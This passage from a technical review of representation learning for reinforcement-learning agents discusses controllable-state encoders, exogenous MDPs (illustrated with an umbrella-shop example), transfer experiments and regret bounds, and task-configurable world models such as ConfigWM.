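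Giving the low-level controller only the robot's joints and contacts, instead of the full state, raised success by 10% to 20% for most of the methods tested, including those without the researchers' physics-based loss. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because they use the best checkpoint of each method, averaged over three training runs.

This is fairly direct evidence that a smaller state helps. However, "joints and contacts" omits part of the controllable state as the Ex-BMDP defines it, which includes the cubes because the robot can move them. Leaving the cubes out works because the high-level controller still observes them, and because a cube on the far side of the table doesn't affect how the arm gets to its next target. The result therefore supports giving each level of a controller only the information it needs at that moment, which can be less than everything the agent can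 control.

Giammarino and colleagues also ran a real robot that had to move an object to the centre of a table. They trained four controllers on about 60,000 recorded steps and gave each one 20 attempts. Two of the controllers used an extra loss, under which the estimated distance to the goal should fall at a steady rate along movements in the data. The success rates depended on how close to the centre the object had to finish:

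| Controller | Within 3 cm | Within 5 cm | Within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 25% | 40% | 45% |
| One level with the extra loss | 40% | 50% | 65% |
| Two levels | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Two levels with the extra loss | 50% | 60% | 75% |

Using two levels made no real difference without the extra loss. With the loss, it led to two more successes out of 20 at each distance, which could easily be chance. The simulated gains may carry over to real robots, but this experiment is too small to show it.

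### Transfer to new goals, tasks and surroundings

Generalising to new goals in the same environment is the easiest case. The controllable state doesn't depend on a reward, so the corridor agent can use the same table to reach cell 0 or cell 4. AC-State and PcLast both work this way, and neither needs more data when the goal changes.

Generalising to new tasks is a harder test. Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna (2023), in *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation*, studied imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert's demonstrations. They trained encoders on demonstrations of many tasks, froze them, and then trained a small policy on a few demonstrations of another task. For example, an encoder trained on opening, closing and unlocking a door had to support a policy for locking it. They used six simulated datasets, with 450 to 10,000 demonstrations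 for the encoder and usually two to ten for the new task.

A one-step inverse model was the only method that consistently did better than using data augmentation and training a network from scratch on the new demonstrations. Its advantage was largest when there were few demonstrations. When the encoder's training data included other demonstrations of the same task, policies using the inverse model's representation did as well as policies that received the simulator's true state. Adding information from several steps made little difference, which suggests that mergers like those in the corridor example were not a serious problem in these tasks.

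Their analysis also explains why two alternatives did worse. Suppose some demonstrators in the corridor are heading for cell 0 and others for cell 4. An image of cell 2 doesn't show where the demonstrator is going, so behaviour cloning can't determine whether the next move is left or right. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the best prediction is the same for every image, so an encoder can ignore the image without making its predictions worse. An inverse model is also given the next image, which shows which way the demonstrator went. The second alternative was to train the encoder to predict the next observation. Its codes predicted the true state about as well as an inverse model's on training data but much worse on new data, probably because they also contained a lot of irrelevant detail.

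These results are evidence that the representations transfer, and they show that fewer new demonstrations are needed, but only when hundreds or thousands of old ones are already available. All the tests were in simulation, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues say the results might differ in real scenes with more visual variety.

There is less evidence about new surroundings. The AC-State theorem covers only images like those in the training data, so it gives no guarantee about how a neural network will behave when the television shows an unfamiliar programme. Islam and colleagues found that most methods did worst when each episode had a different background video. They suspect that the encoders had learned associations with particular background pixels, which no longer held in the next episode. Bastankhah and colleagues tested a skill-learning representation that ignored a kind of noise absent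 from its training, but that noise was in separate inputs. In a corridor with seven cells, the agent would need new codes and new transitions, however well its encoder ignored the television.

### Could data augmentation do the same job?

Augmentation is a much simpler way to make an agent ignore irrelevant details. The training program shifts, crops or recolours each image at random, and the agent learns to act the same way regardless. In Islam and colleagues' comparison on plain backgrounds, only one of the five methods that pretrained an encoder had a higher average score than DrQ, which relies on augmentation. That method was ACRO, which learns by predicting actions. It scored 14% more than DrQ, and its policy also trained on augmented images, so this gain is in addition to the benefit of augmentation. In imitation learning, Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found that predicting actions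 helped more than augmentation alone, while most other ways of pretraining an encoder did not.

Augmentation removes only the kinds of variation that its designers choose. Shifting the corridor image by a few pixels teaches the agent that small shifts don't matter, but not that the television programme is irrelevant. Augmentation can also remove too much. When Islam and colleagues trained a decoder to redraw images from DrQ's codes, the background was blurred, as it should be, but the cheetah's pose was missing too.

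### Could a general-purpose image encoder do the same job?

An agent can also use an encoder already trained on a very large collection of images or videos, as DINO-WM does, instead of learning a state from its own experience. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested two such encoders, and neither consistently beat training from scratch. With one of them, trained to classify photographs, policies fitted the training demonstrations closely but predicted the expert's actions poorly on new ones. However, both encoders were small networks by current standards.

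Newer encoders can work very well. *DINO-WAM* (2026) trains a robot policy that also predicts future image features, and compares three encoders on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Average success was 97.6% with DINOv2, 95.0% with SigLIP and 93.8% with V-JEPA 2. With another way of generating the predictions, it was 95.8% with SigLIP and 95.7% with DINOv2. A controllable-state encoder would have little room to improve on these rates, at least on similar tasks.

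On other tasks, general-purpose encoders are much less reliable. *Exploring Conditions for Diffusion models in Robotic Control* (2025) tested DINOv2, SigLIP and a third encoder, Theia, on five simulated control tasks. These are three of the task scores and the average over all five:

| Encoder | Reacher | Cheetah Run | Walker Stand | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 22.5 | 27.1 | 87.6 | 52.5 |
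| SigLIP | 87.1 | 18.6 | 81.4 | 60.8 |
| Theia | 61.4 | 43.8 | 85.3 | 64.6 |

DINOv2 performed best on Walker Stand but was far behind on Reacher, where the agent has to see a thin arm and a small target. According to the paper, the results were weak because the encoders weren't trained for any particular task.

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* identifies one way a general-purpose encoder can hurt control. The researchers trained world models on top of two frozen encoders, using a loss that reconstructs action sequences. Control succeeded with iBOT and failed with DINOv2. They then moved the simulated system very slightly and measured how far each encoder's features moved. iBOT's features changed roughly in proportion, while DINOv2 amplified the same changes 22 to 26 times. The researchers attribute this to DINOv2's training, which separates images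 as much as possible and so exaggerates tiny visual differences. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) compares a wider range of encoders and finds that encoders that capture more of the environment's structure tend to be better for control.

A frozen encoder is also limited in a more basic way, because its training ends before the agent takes its first action and so cannot separate the agent's own maze from the eight others on the screen. A later stage has to separate them using the record of actions. The iBOT experiment shows that the two approaches can be combined. In the latent-action experiments on robot videos, DINOv2 features helped, but true action labels helped much more. None of these studies compares a general-purpose encoder directly with AC-State or ACDF on the same task, so it remains unclear how much a provably minimal state would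 add.

### Do the distractors favour the method?

Many of the experiments use distractors that fit the Ex-BMDP almost perfectly. In a test with the simulated cheetah, Koul and colleagues placed the controlled agent's image in a grid with pictures from unrelated recordings. The agent and those pictures could not affect each other. The other eight agents in AC-State's maze experiment were equally independent of the controlled agent.

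Tests with artificial video backgrounds don't show how much an agent saves by ignoring what it can't control in real surroundings, where a robot's shadow moves with it and people step out of its way. By the strict definition, the controllable state has to include both the shadow and the people, so ignoring everything else saves less.

Results without added distractors are therefore a useful check, and they are mixed. ACRO and the inverse model for imitation both kept their lead on plain images. Among world models, StarWM scored slightly below DreamerV3 without background video, and CF-JEPA did worse than LeWorldModel's published results on two of four clean tasks. These world models show an advantage mainly when there are distractors to filter out.

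The robot arm test of AC-State had more natural distractors than most experiments, with real lights, toys and passers-by, but the arm had only nine positions and no task to learn.

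## When does discarding uncontrollable features lose something the agent needs?

An agent can't control weather, prices or traffic, but they often determine which action is best. A robot loses nothing by ignoring a television if the programme affects neither its movements nor its reward.

### A shop that can't control the weather

Suppose a shopkeeper sees the weather each morning and orders umbrellas to arrive the next morning. Ten customers want an umbrella on a wet day, but only two do on a dry day. Each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.8. An umbrella costs the shop £4 and sells for £10.

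Tomorrow is the last day of the season, today's stock will sell out, and any umbrellas left tomorrow evening will be worthless. Each umbrella after the second sells only if tomorrow is wet. If today is wet, each of these extra umbrellas brings in £8 on average, so the shopkeeper should order ten, for an expected profit of £44. If today is dry, each brings in only £2, which is less than it costs, so the shopkeeper should order two, for an expected profit of £12. With wet and dry days equally common, the profit averages £28. If the state leaves out the weather, the shopkeeper's best policy is to order ten every time, which earns £20 on average.

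The strict Ex-BMDP doesn't allow the weather to be exogenous here. If $s$ is the morning's stock, $e$ is the weather, $d(e)$ is the demand and $a$ is the order, then

$$s' = \max(s - d(e),\, 0) + a.$$

An agent that starts with ten umbrellas and orders two will have two the next morning if today is wet and ten if it is dry. The order doesn't affect the weather, but the weather affects the stock, so the weather and the stock don't evolve independently. Like the corridor's automatic door, the weather has to be included in a correct controllable state. Keeping it also helps predict the agent's action. If the stock is ten on two successive mornings, the order was ten if the first day was wet and two if it was dry.

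In an example from Maran and colleagues, an agent has to sell a block of shares during a day. Its holdings fall by exactly the number it sells, whatever the price, so the holdings and the price satisfy the strict Ex-BMDP. An inverse model can work out each sale from the holdings before and after, without the price. The encoder could therefore recover the controllable state perfectly and still leave the agent unable to choose a good time to sell. The Ex-BMDP's dynamics don't include reward, so recovering the controllable state doesn't guarantee that it is enough for a particular task.

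### The broader exogenous MDP

A broader exogenous MDP covers both cases:

$$P(s', e' \mid s, e, a) = P(s' \mid s, e, a)\; P(e' \mid e), \qquad r = r(s, e, a).$$

The exogenous state $e$ still evolves by itself, but it can now affect both the controllable dynamics and the reward. In another example from Maran and colleagues, a reservoir operator decides how much water to release but can't control how much flows in. The best release depends on the inflow, so the policy needs the inflow as an input.

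Real ordering systems use this kind of model. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (Maggiar, 2026) describes a method developed at Amazon for deciding how much of each product to buy. The policy receives a fixed-length history of exogenous observations and the part of the state that its orders affect. Because orders don't change the exogenous history, the company can test a new policy by replaying old records.

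### Removing part of the reward

An agent may be able to remove exogenous rewards even when it has to keep the exogenous state. Dietterich and colleagues write the reward as a sum:

$$r = r_{\text{exo}}(e) + r_{\text{end}}(s, e, a).$$

They prove that the best achievable value with $h$ steps left splits in the same way:

$$V_h(s, e) = V_h^{\text{exo}}(e) + V_h^{\text{end}}(s, e).$$

With one step left, $r_{\text{exo}}(e)$ is the same for every action, so it can't change which action is best. With more steps left, the action doesn't affect $e'$, so the expected future exogenous reward is also the same for every action. Any policy that is best for $r_{\text{end}}$ is therefore best for the full reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (Trimponias and Dietterich, 2023) gives the same guarantee in a later version of the theory.

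For example, suppose the umbrella shop also has a café whose takings depend only on the weather. The shopkeeper can subtract the café's takings from the reward without changing how many umbrellas it is best to order. The umbrella takings are £10 times the smaller of stock and demand, so they depend on the weather and the stock together, and the part that depends on both has to stay in the reward.

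The weather must also remain an input to the policy after the café's takings are dropped, because $r_{\text{end}}$ and the next stock still depend on it. The agent can safely drop both the exogenous reward and the exogenous state if neither $r_{\text{end}}$ nor the controllable dynamics depend on $e$.

Removing a reward doesn't always speed up learning. The number of trials needed to estimate a policy's value grows with the variance of the total reward, at least according to the bound that Dietterich and colleagues use. If $B_{\text{exo}}$ and $B_{\text{end}}$ are the total exogenous and endogenous rewards in an episode, removing the exogenous part lowers this bound only if

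$$\mathrm{Var}[B_{\text{exo}}] > -2\,\mathrm{Cov}[B_{\text{exo}}, B_{\text{end}}].$$

The café could violate this condition if it is busiest on dry days, when umbrellas sell badly. Suppose umbrella takings have a standard deviation of £30, café takings have one of £20, and the two are perfectly negatively correlated. Their sum then has a standard deviation of £10. Removing the café raises the variance from 100 to 900, so the bound on the number of trials becomes nine times as large.

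In a simulated mobile phone network, built from five days of data on 105 cells, removing the exogenous reward cut the time to convergence from about 255 steps to 165. The agent observed the full state in both cases. In an artificial problem that violated the condition, an agent given the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than one given the full reward, as predicted. However, two algorithms that had to find the exogenous part from data kept up with the full-reward agent, because they found exogenous variation that the researchers hadn't noticed.

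### Why known structure helps even when nothing is discarded

The shopkeeper already knows how sales and orders change the stock, and only has to learn how the weather behaves. Maran and colleagues analyse problems like this, where the agent knows the controllable dynamics and observes the exogenous state. They measure regret, the total reward an agent loses over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy.

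Let $S_e$ be the number of exogenous states, $S_c$ the number of controllable states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the length of an episode. Leaving out logarithmic terms, the bounds are:

| Algorithm | Order of the regret bound |
|---|---|
| UCBVI, a standard method that learns all the dynamics | $H^2\sqrt{S_e S_c A K} + H^3 (S_e S_c)^2 A$ |
| ExAVI, which learns only the exogenous dynamics | $H^2\sqrt{S_e K} + H^3 S_e^2$ |
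| ExAQ, a version of Q-learning that uses the known dynamics | $\sqrt{H^5 S_e K}$ |

With 100 stock levels and 100 possible orders, the first term of ExAVI's bound is $\sqrt{100 \times 100} = 100$ times smaller than UCBVI's. The researchers also prove that every algorithm has some problem on which its regret is at least of order $\sqrt{S_e K}$. So no algorithm can improve on ExAVI's dependence on $S_e$ and $K$ in the long run, although the upper and lower bounds still differ in their dependence on $H$.

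The shopkeeper needs less data because they can reuse each observation. After a wet day, they can calculate what every possible order would have earned. Weather data also arrive at the same rate whatever the shopkeeper orders, so there is no reason to place a bad order just to learn more.

These bounds grow with the number of exogenous states, whereas PPE and similar methods are designed to have bounds that don't. ExAVI assumes the controllable dynamics are known, which PPE has to learn, but it may need the exogenous state, which PPE can ignore. Including the corridor's television in ExAVI's state would add 1,000 exogenous states to its bound for no benefit.

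In a taxi task with three road junctions that were blocked at random, ExAVI reached the best policy within a few episodes, while UCBVI took thousands. In a share-selling task with 1,000 possible prices, ExAQ converged within about 10 to 100 episodes. PPO reached a similar return but was unstable. These improvements are large, but ExAVI and ExAQ were given the controllable dynamics, while the other methods had to learn what they needed.

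#### Is exploration ever necessary?

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, study agents that always take the action that currently looks best. When there are few enough states to list in a table, they prove that such an agent can achieve regret of order $H^2 S_e \sqrt{K}$. This bound grows faster with $S_e$ than ExAVI's, which scales with $\sqrt{S_e}$, but they also extend the approach to continuous stock levels.

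Their method for the continuous case, LSVI-PE, estimates the value of the stock after an order but before the next demand is known. It calculates this value at a fixed set of stock levels, called anchors, and uses a linear formula for the levels in between. For example, with anchors at 30 and 40 umbrellas, the value of 37 could be a weighted average of the two. If there are $N$ anchors and $d$ features in the formula, the regret is of order

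$$\left(\sqrt{N/\lambda_0} + \sqrt{d}\right) S_e H \sqrt{K},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is larger when the anchors cover the features well. The bound doesn't grow with the number of possible stock levels or orders. It does require the linear formula to fit the true values and to keep fitting as the stock changes. Otherwise, an approximation error can add to the regret in every episode.

In an experiment with five controllable states, five exogenous states and three actions, the greedy agent had less regret over 250 episodes than one that also received a bonus for uncertainty. LSVI-PE also did better than a version with such a bonus at deciding how much of a commodity to store as its price changed.

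The greedy approach can fail if the agent doesn't know the reward function or the controllable dynamics. Suppose a second supplier is cheaper, but the shopkeeper wrongly believes it is more expensive. Watching the weather will never correct that belief, so a greedy shopkeeper may keep using the first supplier and overpay on every order. Liang and colleagues prove that every purely greedy algorithm has some problem of this kind on which its regret grows in proportion to $K$. A shopkeeper who sees only sales has a similar difficulty, because after selling out they can't tell how many more customers wanted an umbrella.

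Liang and colleagues also say that earlier methods, including those of Dietterich and colleagues and Efroni and colleagues, produce worse policies because they filter out useful exogenous information. That is a fair warning about applying the strict Ex-BMDP to a shop, but it doesn't apply to the agents in the phone network experiment, which lost the exogenous reward but still saw the exogenous state.

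### When predicting actions isn't enough

In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly and colleagues ask which training objectives always preserve enough information to act well. They call a representation sufficient if two states can share a code only when every action has the same best achievable future reward in both. They compare objectives that maximise

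$$I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t) \quad \text{and} \quad I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t),$$

where $Z_t$ is the code at time $t$ and $A_t$ is the action. The forward objective, on the left, favours codes that make the next code predictable from the current code and action. The inverse objective, on the right, favours codes that reveal the action.

A counterexample proves that the inverse objective isn't always sufficient. In it, the learned representation merges two states that need different actions, much as the modulo-3 codes do in the corridor. Planning with the merged state earns 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the original states.

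A longer prediction horizon would prevent such a merger in some systems, but no horizon would prevent it in their experiment, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. Neither object's position affects how the other moves, so predicting the paddle's movements never requires the fruit's position, even though the reward depends on it.

Rakelly and colleagues trained encoders on 50,000 random transitions and then froze them. Agents with the inverse encoder learned more slowly and finished with lower returns than agents with the forward encoder. A decoder also couldn't recover the fruit's position accurately from the inverse codes. The gap was larger when ten coloured circles appeared at random in the background.

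The forward objective is sufficient for every reward function, but only because it keeps everything that is predictable, including a television programme. Rakelly and colleagues suspect that any representation that serves every task must contain at least as much information as the smallest one that maximises the forward objective. If they are right, the designer can keep less only by restricting which tasks the agent may face.

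### People, new tools and crowded scenes

#### People near a robot

A person who can step into a robot arm's path belongs in the controllable state, but an encoder can only learn to include people from data in which they affect the arm's movement. If the training data contain no such cases, perhaps because a supervisor always stops the arm in time, representing people won't improve an inverse model's predictions.

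People can also matter only through the reward. If the arm can knock someone over without slowing down, the person's position may not help predict the arm's actions, even though the harm depends on both positions. Rakelly and colleagues give a similar example of a self-driving car that could run a red light because an inverse model left out the light's colour.

A designer can preserve information about people and traffic lights by giving the agent separate inputs for them or by training the encoder to predict harm before it happens. An encoder trained to predict only the immediate reward may detect danger too late, since the reward may not change until a collision.

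#### A new tool

Suppose someone gives the corridor agent a remote control for the television. The channel is now controllable, but the old encoder gives every television frame the same code, so the agent can't plan to change the channel or tell from its latent state whether the remote control worked. It needs a new encoder, trained on data that include the new action.

The old recordings may still be useful if they contain the original images, but if the agent stored only the five codes, it has lost the information about the television. The same applies when a robot gets a longer gripper and can reach objects that used to be part of the background.

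#### Many controllable objects

A warehouse robot might be able to move each of 20 boxes to any of ten places. If several boxes can share a place, there are $10^{20}$ arrangements. The controllable state has to distinguish all of them, so even a perfect minimal encoder leaves far too many states for a table. If the current task involves only one box, the agent needs that box's position and whatever might get in its way, but training a representation without a task gives no information about which box that will be.

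### Choosing what is relevant later

One option is to let each task determine what the encoder keeps. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the encoder a short text query along with the image. For a query such as "red ball", the method, ConfigWM, is meant to produce the features of a clean image that contains the red ball but not the other balls. The same scene can therefore have a different latent state for each task.

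Training used about 57 million pairs of cluttered and clean images. The researchers cut moving objects out of other recordings, recoloured them and added up to eight to each scene. They trained the encoder to match the clean image's features, froze it, and trained an action-conditioned world model on its output. The planner searches for actions whose predicted state is close to the goal, as in LeWorldModel.

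They compared ConfigWM with LeWorldModel and with a world model built on frozen DINOv2 features without a query. Each model was trained and tested with the same number of distractors. The success rates were:

| Task and distractors | Random actions | LeWorldModel | DINOv2 features | ConfigWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, none | 30% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| TwoRoom, eight | 30% | 41% | 53% | 94% |
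| Push-T, none | 4% | 81% | 59% | 49% |
| Push-T, eight | 4% | 6% | 4% | 36% |
| OGBench Cube, none | 53% | 81% | 81% | 83% |
| OGBench Cube, eight | 53% | 53% | 53% | 68% |

With eight distractors, the other two models performed close to random on Push-T and Cube, while ConfigWM still partly worked. Its advantage on Cube is smaller than it looks from the raw score, because random actions already succeed 53% of the time.

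On clean Push-T images, however, ConfigWM did much worse than LeWorldModel, a larger performance drop than CF-JEPA had on clean scenes. The query probably isn't the only cause, because the model with DINOv2 features and no query also did worse than LeWorldModel. LeWorldModel trains its whole encoder for the task environment, while the other two build their world models on frozen features.

Shen and colleagues also gave ConfigWM the wrong query, such as "blue ball" when the task involved the red one. Average success with distractors fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% for random actions. The query therefore controls what the planner can use, but choosing the wrong information as relevant can remove nearly all the benefit.

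The tests don't show whether ConfigWM would keep an uncontrollable feature that matters but isn't named in the query. The added objects were pasted into the images, so they could never block the agent or change its reward. The clean training images also kept the goal and the objects needed for the task, so the researchers had already decided what else was relevant. For the umbrella shop, a query about stock would work only if the encoder had learned from its training examples to keep the weather too.

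The researchers also trained the encoder on real videos of people and robots, with irrelevant objects added by an image-editing model. A simple classifier's average precision at finding the added objects fell from 0.55 to 0.37, averaged over four visual encoders, but stayed at about 0.6 for task-relevant regions. They didn't test planning on these videos, so it's unclear whether the resulting features would help a real robot act.
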